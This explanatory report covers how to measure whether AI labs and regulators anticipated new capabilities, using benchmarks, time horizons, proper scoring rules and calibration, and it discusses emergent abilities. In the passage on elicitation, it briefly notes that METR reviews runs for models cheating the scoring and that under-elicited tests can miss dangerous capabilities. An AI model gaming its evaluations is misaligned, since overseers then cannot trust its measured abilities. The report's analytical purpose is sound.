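# Measuring how well AI labs and regulators anticipate new AI capabilities

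## What does it mean to anticipate a capability?

In July 2025, an AI system from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading world mathematics competition for school students. Three years earlier, participants in a large forecasting tournament had given that outcome less than a one-in-ten chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the tournament's record.

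Misses like this matter because AI companies (usually called "labs") and governments plan around what they expect AI systems to do soon. Labs use these expectations to decide which dangers to test for and how heavily to guard their models. Legislatures pass laws that take effect years later and apply to systems nobody has built yet. Once those systems exist, outsiders can check how accurate the expectations were. So far, researchers have mostly checked individuals and panels of forecasters. They have seldom audited whole institutions, which can employ good forecasters and still fail to anticipate new capabilities.

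A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability under stated conditions. The conditions are easy to leave out of a prediction, but they affect when it comes true. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six Olympiad problems, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal computer language, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the 2025 system worked from the ordinary wording and solved five problems within the contestants' four and a half hours. A 2022 prediction that "AI will solve Olympiad problems" would have come true in either 2024 or 2025, depending on which conditions the forecaster meant.

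A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because nobody prompted it in the right way. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability when, roughly, it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that account, a single failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

### Expecting, detecting, preparing, acting

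To anticipate a capability is to expect it before it appears and to prepare for it in time. An institution can succeed or fail separately at each of four tasks: expecting the capability, ideally in writing and with a date; detecting it in a model the institution already has; preparing safeguards or rules; and putting them into force before the harm they address becomes possible.

Forecasting a capability is different from preparing for it. Suppose two labs worry that their next models will help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Lab A puts the chance at 10% but finishes its safeguards before release because the harm would be so great. Lab B puts the chance at 80% and says so publicly, but starts work on safeguards only after release. If both models turn out to have the capability, Lab B made the better forecast, but only Lab A had safeguards ready. A regulator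 with excellent forecasters can also be unprepared if it expects a capability within a year but needs three years to put rules in place.

Lab A's forecast may not have been bad, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Judging it requires many forecasts and a scoring rule. A capability surprise is a capability that arrives much earlier, later or stronger than a recorded expectation. Late arrivals count because a government that writes rules for a danger ten years off has spent money and political attention it could have used elsewhere.

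Lead time is the gap between an institution's recorded warning and the arrival of the capability, so it also depends on which date counts as the arrival. A capability arrives in a lab when training ends, but the staff notice it only when somebody runs the right test, and it reaches the public later still. When DeepMind announced its Olympiad result, it planned to give a version of the model to trusted testers first and to paying subscribers afterwards. A regulator who learns of a capability from the announcement has less time than the lab had, and a fair audit has to allow for that.

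### How a model comes by its capabilities

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers feed an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm adjusts those numbers so that the network gradually gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The network picks up skills such as chemistry and French because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text, tends to fall smoothly as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used) increases. But the loss is an average over all sorts of text, so nobody can tell from a lower loss alone which new tasks the model can do.

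In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer. According to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Labs have used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. DeepMind gave its Olympiad system an extra round of reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and multi-step problems.

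A forecaster has to anticipate the effects of two stages of training, and of the tools, instructions and computing time that people add afterward. A capability can therefore appear months after a model's training ends.

### Measuring what a model can do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score AI systems. Forecasts about benchmarks resolve clearly, because either some model scored 80% by December or none did. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. Its data also show that a test can be useful over only a narrow range of ability. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock version of a hard American competition exam, so one test was too easy to measure its ability well and the other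 was too hard. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock exam, and evaluators needed a harder set, FrontierMath, where it scored 27%.

A capability index tries to get round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%; if α × (C − D) is 1 it should score about 73%, and if it is 2, about 88%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together, which in one version came to 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks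 overlap, two models that never sat the same test can still receive comparable numbers.

The index's scale is a convention. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch AI also found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models came in. The acceleration may be real, but some of it could come from the choice of tests, because many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which labs train reasoning models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. This supports a real acceleration, though less strongly than it would if the measures didn't favour the same kinds of work.

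The time horizon swaps abstract points for human working hours. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve much like the one above:

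chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

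A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though people often take it to mean that the model works for two hours. The model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

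The estimates are also rough, and they became rougher as models exceeded the range of the task list. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and higher for the latest models it measured. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in those times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of the doubling rate is therefore easier to grade than a forecast of a specific horizon, such as "24 hours by December".

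*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks but still reported that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers, who judged none of the results useful. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures from real work inside two labs. At an 80% success rate, it finds the estimates 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The two kinds of figures do not measure quite the same thing, but METR itself warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work.

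A more basic objection is that general capability has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a benchmark point, an index point or an hour of time horizon is not a fixed amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If hours measured capability directly, that one upgrade would be a larger gain than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Taking logarithms, so that each doubling counts as one step, only partly solves the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,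 although both are tenfold gains.

The objection is strong against claims about how big an advance was. It is much weaker against claims about when a specific event happened, because timing can be measured in months. An auditor can fix a task and a success rate in advance and then report, for example, that the capability arrived fourteen months before the institution expected it. This doesn't require a theory of general capability.

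All of these measures depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. A lab that skips this work can honestly report that it found no dangerous capability in a model that has one. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the mock competition exam when it answered directly and 78% when it was allowed to reason at length in writing. DeepMind gave its Olympiad system a collection of good solutions and general hints on approaching the problems. METR first tries different tools and set-ups on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each real task and has reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.

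### Who is judged, and on what record

This report covers the labs, the regulators that apply rules to them, the legislatures that write the rules, and government institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Each kind of institution leaves different evidence of what it anticipated.

| Record | Who leaves it | What it bears on | Difficulty for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
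| Dated probabilities | Mostly individual forecasters, sometimes staff | Expecting | Institutions rarely publish any |
| Public statements | All of them | Expecting | Vague wording; a wish to impress investors or calm voters |
| Evaluation reports | Labs, state institutes | Detecting | Uneven elicitation; secret evidence |
| Policy thresholds | Labs, some regulators | Expecting, preparing | A named danger often has no date |
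| Laws and rules | Legislatures, regulators | Preparing, acting in time | The text reflects bargaining as well as foresight |
| Budgets and hiring | All of them | Preparing, acting in time | The same money serves several purposes |

Probabilities are the easiest to grade, but they must be written down beforehand because people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with systematic tracking of who was right. Institutions can also keep such records of their own forecasts without waiting for a tournament.

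Thresholds are the next best form of anticipation. A lab's safety framework is a published policy that names in advance the dangerous capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also describes a test for a similar capability, in which evaluators ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. Laws can set thresholds too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a rule that relies on training compute continuing to track danger.

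Labs often keep the best evidence about themselves private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal evaluations and monitoring. Later that year, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can check later whether METR's conclusions came true, but they can't tell whether those conclusions were well founded or lucky.

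## How can a forecast be scored once the outcome is known?

One outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong, so an auditor needs a batch of forecasts. The auditor also needs a resolution for each forecast, which is a decision, by rules fixed beforehand, on whether the event happened. A formula then combines the forecasts and their resolutions into a score.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual formula is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

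Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a lab assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to three events, and only the first and third happen. The squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.64. Their average, 0.337, is the lab's Brier score. Almost two thirds of the score comes from the third event, which the lab thought unlikely.

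Squaring the gaps gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's choice of p affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21, while the same person saying 100% can expect 0.30. If the auditor averaged the plain gaps without squaring them, the honest answer would have an expected score of 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so exaggeration would pay. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when only the forecaster's real belief earns the best expected score. A review of such rules, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), counts the Brier score among them, along with the logarithmic score:

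logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are again better. The two rules differ most when an event happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely. Suppose one forecaster gave such an event 2% and another gave it 9%. Their Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.83, which are close. Their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 2.4, which are further apart because this rule compares probabilities by their ratio, and 9% is four and a half times 2%. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

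The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose that one of ten dangerous capabilities arrives within the year, and that a dismissive forecaster gave each a 1% chance while a worried one gave each 20%. The dismissive forecaster does slightly better on the Brier score (0.098 to 0.100, where lower is better), but the worried forecaster does clearly better on the logarithmic score (0.36 to 0.47, where lower is also better). Proper scoring rules all agree that a perfect forecast is best, but as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes, they can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

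There is a good case for using the logarithmic score for dangerous capabilities, since a planner should treat a 1% risk very differently from a 20% risk. But in a short record, one confident miss can outweigh all the other forecasts. The blogger accelxr points out in *Automated Oracle* that a cautious forecaster with few questions to answer may move every probability toward 50% to avoid this, which defeats the rule's purpose of encouraging honesty. An auditor with a short record would do best to publish both scores.

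### Calibration and its limits

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster says 70%, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. To measure calibration, an auditor sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability and calculates

calibration error = average of (pₖ − oₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability stated in group k and oₖ is the share of events in that group that happened. The average runs over all the forecasts, so bigger groups count for more.

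In October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues published a test of calibration in the journal PNAS, using about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. These platforms combine many people's predictions into one probability, mostly through betting. The questions covered twelve domains and ran from hours to years ahead. The researchers found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract, which the economist Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. This held on all the platforms and in many of the domains, though the researchers also found systematic errors in some high-stakes areas.

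A Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), adds that the data comprised 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years and that calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. The platforms' probabilities were too high for events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events in elections. If AI questions follow the same pattern as other technology questions, an auditor who compares a lab with a prediction market should expect the market's probabilities to be slightly too high. A separate analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), also found that calibration varies with the subject and the time left before a contract resolves, and that political prices were too close to 50%.

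Calibration alone is a poor measure of how much a forecaster knows. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) criticises the PNAS study on this ground. In a sport without draws, half of all teams playing on a given day must win. A market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but provide no information about which teams would win. A market that gave each team either a 0% or a 100% chance, and was wrong about 1% of games, would be slightly less calibrated but far more useful.

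The Brier score captures the difference, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is the average of (oₖ − ō)², where ō is the share of all events that happened. It is large when the forecaster separates events that mostly happen from events that mostly don't. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the questions. In Decker's example, uncertainty is 0.25 for both markets. The market that always says 50% has no calibration error and no discrimination, so it scores 0.25. The confident market has a calibration error of 0.0001 and a discrimination of 0.2401, so it scores 0.01.

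The uncertainty term also explains why auditors can't compare raw Brier scores across sets of questions. If only one event in a hundred happens, a forecaster who gives everything 1% scores about 0.01 without knowing anything about the particular events. If half the events happen, a forecaster has to know something about them to score 0.15.

The markets are still useful despite Decker's objection. When he compared their Brier scores with those of other forecasts, the markets did consistently better in every area except sport, where he compared them with other betting markets. His objection does weaken the case made in an early version of the PNAS study, *The knowability of the future*, whose abstract concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". Good calibration early in a contract's life can't show that, because a crowd that knows little can be calibrated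 by staying close to the base rate. According to NEWSru.co.il, accuracy improved as events drew near mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The published abstract concludes more modestly that the combined forecasts contain meaningful information.

### Beating a baseline

To allow for easy and hard questions, an auditor can score a simple rule on the same questions and see whether the institution did better. The result is the skill score:

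skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who equals the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. The lab in the earlier example scored 0.337. Suppose a baseline that extended recent trends gave the same three events 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Its squared gaps are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.18. The lab's skill is 1 − 0.337/0.18, or −0.87, so it would have done better to extend the trend.

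Simple baselines are often hard to beat. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), specialists in *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert predictions, had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The PNAS study found prediction markets well calibrated on average, but Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found them worse than simple rules at forecasting disease outbreaks.

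A hit rate means little without a baseline for how likely the predicted events were. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so the 48% hit rate should not be compared with coin-flipping. It would be remarkable if each event had a one-in-ten chance. The report also concedes that someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without telling anyone anything useful. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, outsiders cannot calculate the forecasters' skill from the hit rate alone.

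Comparing a forecast with a strong baseline can also show whether its accuracy came from copying a public source. *The copier line* compares 527 entries in ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems forecast real events, with the market prices on the same questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. One model's predictions followed the prices it had been shown so closely that it was probably only adjusting them. Similarly, a lab that published the public trend line as its own forecast could get an excellent Brier score, but its skill against that trend would be zero.

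### Scoring dates and pace

Many forecasts about AI give a date or a number instead of a probability for one event. If the forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, an auditor can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the capability arriving by date x. H(x) is 0 before the capability arrives and 1 from then on. In effect, the formula computes a Brier score for every possible deadline and adds them up. The result is in units of time, and for a forecaster who names a single date, it equals the time between that date and the actual arrival. Some statisticians put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, as *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) does, so a reader should check whether higher or lower is better in a published score.

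The CRPS, where lower is better, favours forecasts that are narrow and right. Suppose one lab spreads its probability evenly over months 12 to 24 from now, and another spreads it evenly over months 0 to 36. If the capability arrives in month 18, the narrow forecast scores 1 month and the wide one 3. If it arrives in month 30, outside the narrow range, the narrow forecast scores 10 months and the wide one 7. When a capability hasn't arrived by the time of the audit, the auditor can still sum the squared gaps up to the audit date, so a forecaster who expected it much earlier is still penalised.

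Public statements seldom contain a full spread of dates, so auditors usually need cruder measures. The simplest is the error in months, which is the forecast date minus the actual date. It shows how early or late a forecast was, which a yes-or-no grade does not. The State of AI Report finds that most of its misses were wrong about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so the warning would have been useful to a government that started preparing in 2018.

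An error of six months is large for a forecast one year ahead and small for one five years ahead. The pace multiplier allows for this:

pace multiplier = actual speed / forecast speed

When a forecast predicts when a capability will arrive, the multiplier is the forecast waiting time divided by the actual one. If a lab expected a capability in 12 months and it came in six, the multiplier is 2. If the lab expected it in 60 months and it came in 54, the multiplier is only about 1.1, although the error is six months in both cases. The multiplier can also be used for rates of growth. The doubling time of time horizons fell from about seven months to 3.6, so a forecast that the old rate would continue has a multiplier of about 1.9. The AI Futures Project used a multiplier of this kind to grade its AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story of very fast AI progress.

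Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, shows how to test whether a set of forecasts was too early or too late overall. The survey had asked machine learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. Five and a half years later, Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of them, compared with the roughly nine the researchers had expected. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. He then rescored the forecasts as if the researchers had expected every task to take more or less time.

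| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Everything 1.5 times slower | 0.27 |
| Everything 1.2 times slower | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 |
| Everything 1.2 times faster | 0.21 |
| Everything 1.5 times faster | 0.26 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

None of the sped-up or slowed-down versions scored better than the original forecast, as one would have if the researchers had misjudged the general pace. The shuffled version scored much worse, which suggests that the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

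However, the result depends on awkward judgements. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore counted only public achievements. His 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was seven to fifteen. He also rounded the researchers' probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given, usually 10% or 50%, which may have made the researchers look less accurate than they were.

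For continuous measures such as a capability index, an auditor can ask how far a new model is from the line that earlier models had followed:

years ahead of trend = (actual score − trend's score on that date) / yearly slope

An auditor can convert the gap between a model's score and the trend line into time by dividing it by the line's slope. If the line predicts 150 points and rises 15 points a year, a model that scores 156 is 0.4 years, or about five months, ahead. The result depends heavily on which earlier models the auditor uses to draw the line. With a slope of 8 points a year, the same six-point gap would be nine months. Because scores on the Epoch index began rising faster in 2024, a line fitted to older models would make nearly every recent one look like a surprise. Models also scatter around any line, so a gap means little unless it is larger than the usual scatter. For time horizons,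 an auditor should measure the gap and the slope in doublings instead of hours.

### Errors near the top and bottom of a benchmark

Percentage points become misleading near the ends of a benchmark's scale. A lab that predicts 50% and sees 54% has made a small error. A lab that predicts 95% and sees 99% has also missed by four points, yet the model makes only a fifth as many mistakes as expected. Log-odds reflect this better:

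log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the share of questions answered correctly. The miss from 50% to 54% is 0.16 in log-odds, and the miss from 95% to 99% is 1.65, about ten times larger. At the bottom of the scale the same reasoning applies to a model that gets 5% when the lab expected 1%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives another reason to use log-odds. Taking log-odds undoes the S-shaped curve in its formula and leaves α × (C − D), the scaled gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If capability rises steadily, log-odds also rise steadily, but the percentage score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A forecaster who extends a straight line through percentages will underestimate a low score that is about to rise faster, and may predict more than 100% near the top.

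Log-odds are very sensitive to small errors in a test when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right answers to 99 raises the log-odds by 0.70, although a single mistake in the answer key could cause that change. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. Auditors can reduce these problems by capping scores at the highest level that errors in the test allow, or by using a harder benchmark.

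### Scoring warnings

Institutions often issue warnings without a probability or an exact date. An auditor can still score a warning if it names a capability and a period. The period is necessary because a warning with no end date can never turn out to be false.

Suppose an institution considers 50 possible capabilities over several years. It warns that 16 of them will arrive within 12 months, and 10 of the 50 do arrive.

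| | Capability arrived | Capability did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Institution warned | 8 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Institution did not warn | 2 misses | 32 correct silences |

The institution was right in 40 of 50 cases, or 80%. An institution that never issued a warning would also have been right in 80%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when most of the dangers don't materialise. Comparing warning rates is more informative. The institution warned of 80% of the capabilities that arrived and only 20% of those that didn't, whereas someone who issued warnings at random would have the same rate for both.

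Whether eight false alarms are too many depends on what each kind of error costs. Let a false alarm cost one unit of wasted preparation. If a miss costs five units, the institution's errors cost 18 in total, compared with 50 for never warning and 40 for always warning. If a miss costs 20 units, its errors cost 48, and it would have done better to warn about everything. In general, a warning is worth giving when

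probability > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, preparing is justified once the chance of the capability appearing exceeds about 5%. A lab that sees a 10% chance is then right to prepare, even if the capability never appears.

An institution with many false alarms may have poor foresight, or good foresight and a low threshold for issuing warnings. To tell which, the auditor needs to know the probability the institution assigned to the outcome behind each warning, as well as its decision to warn. False alarms can also do more harm over time if people stop listening to warnings.

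A table of hits and misses leaves out how big the event was. *The futures market is everywhere* (Cohen, 2026), a newspaper column, describes a 2018 International Monetary Fund study of forecasts for 63 countries. Economists had correctly expected recession years to differ from other years, but they badly misjudged how deep the recessions would be. A lab could make the same mistake if it warned that its next model would help with hacking but prepared for much less help than the model gave.

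### Statistical traps

Short records are noisy. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten unrelated events will see six or fewer of them happen about one time in eight. In the three-event example, the lab's skill was −0.87, but the same forecasts would have given +0.24 if the third event had not happened.

One partial remedy is to give less credit to short records. The Prediction Archive, a public database of predictions, ranks people by the Wilson score, which uses the low end of the plausible range for each person's accuracy. Someone with 80 correct predictions out of 100 gets about 0.71, and someone with nine out of ten gets about 0.60. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, reports that the database ranked him first in the world, ahead of fellow economist Bryan Caplan, who had been more accurate on fewer predictions. Tabarrok also warns that some of the statements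 the archive's AI counts as predictions look more like remarks about current events. The same method gives a plausible range of 36% to 59% for the State of AI Report's true hit rate, based on 33 hits out of 69.

Even a long list of questions may hold little evidence if the outcomes move together. Suppose a lab forecasts scores on 20 benchmarks in mathematics and coding, and then a new training method lifts nearly all of them. The lab has made one mistake about the method, though the record shows 20 misses. A standard approximation is

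effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between the errors. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the lab's record is worth about three independent questions. Asking a forecaster for weekly updates on one event multiplies the entries in the same way without adding events. Even the million forecasts in the PNAS study contain fewer than a million independent tests, since many contracts can hang on one election. Auditors can allow for this by treating all the questions that depend on one development as a single block when they calculate the margin of error.

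A lab can deceive itself most easily through its choice of baseline, because if it picks one after seeing the outcomes, it can nearly always find one that it beat. The lab in the example had a skill of −0.87 against the trend, −0.35 against a rule that gives every advance a 50% chance, and +0.38 against a pessimistic rule that gives every advance a 10% chance.

Conversely, a critic can unfairly lower a forecast's skill score by choosing a baseline that relies on hindsight. Levermore's researchers have a skill of 0.24 against a baseline that gives every task a 50% chance. Their skill falls to about 0.12 against a baseline that gives every task 31%, the share that AI had achieved, but nobody in 2016 knew what that share would be.

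Searching many forecasters for a good one is misleading in a similar way. If all 527 entries in the ForecastBench comparison had been exactly as good as the market, about 13 would have appeared to beat it by luck at the usual 5% significance level. Two actually did, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

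## Were emergent abilities real surprises or effects of measurement?

An auditor's choice of metric can make the same progress look steady or sudden. Researchers began to argue about this in 2022, because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. If they really did, a lab could test a small model thoroughly and still learn little about the dangers of the next one.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

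The dispute started with models from 2020 to 2022. A simple formula could describe how their pretraining loss fell as compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) increased. Individual skills improved much less regularly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

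A model's loss can fall smoothly even while one skill changes fast, because loss is an average over many predictions. Loss can therefore be easier to forecast than an individual skill.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, supplied the standard definition. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of scores against training compute, the curve stays near the level of guessing and then climbs steeply. Their list of examples included these:

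| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Math word problems with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

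The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance, although two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, had not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data might explain the difference.

The last row of the table is close to a documented surprise. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then passed the test with a bigger model of the same general design. But GPT-3's developers had given no date or probability, so an auditor couldn't score their expectation.

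*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some studies use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that a model's developers did not explicitly train for, such as legal reasoning. An ability can be emergent in that sense even if people correctly predicted when it would appear.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues warned that a metric that gives no credit for partly correct answers might hide gradual improvement. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed this as a general explanation for emergent abilities and tested it.

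Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. Language models write in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a short word or a few digits. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model's chance of getting that token right is

p = e^(−ℓ)

so a smoothly falling loss means a smoothly rising p. Now suppose that a test gives a point only if all n tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of earning the point is

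p × p × … × p = pⁿ

For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures look very different:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Between the first row and the second, the model's errors fall from five to two, but its whole-answer score is still only 11%. Between the second row and the last, errors fall from two to a half, and the score rises to 60%. A researcher who recorded only whole-answer scores would see little improvement at first and then a sudden increase.

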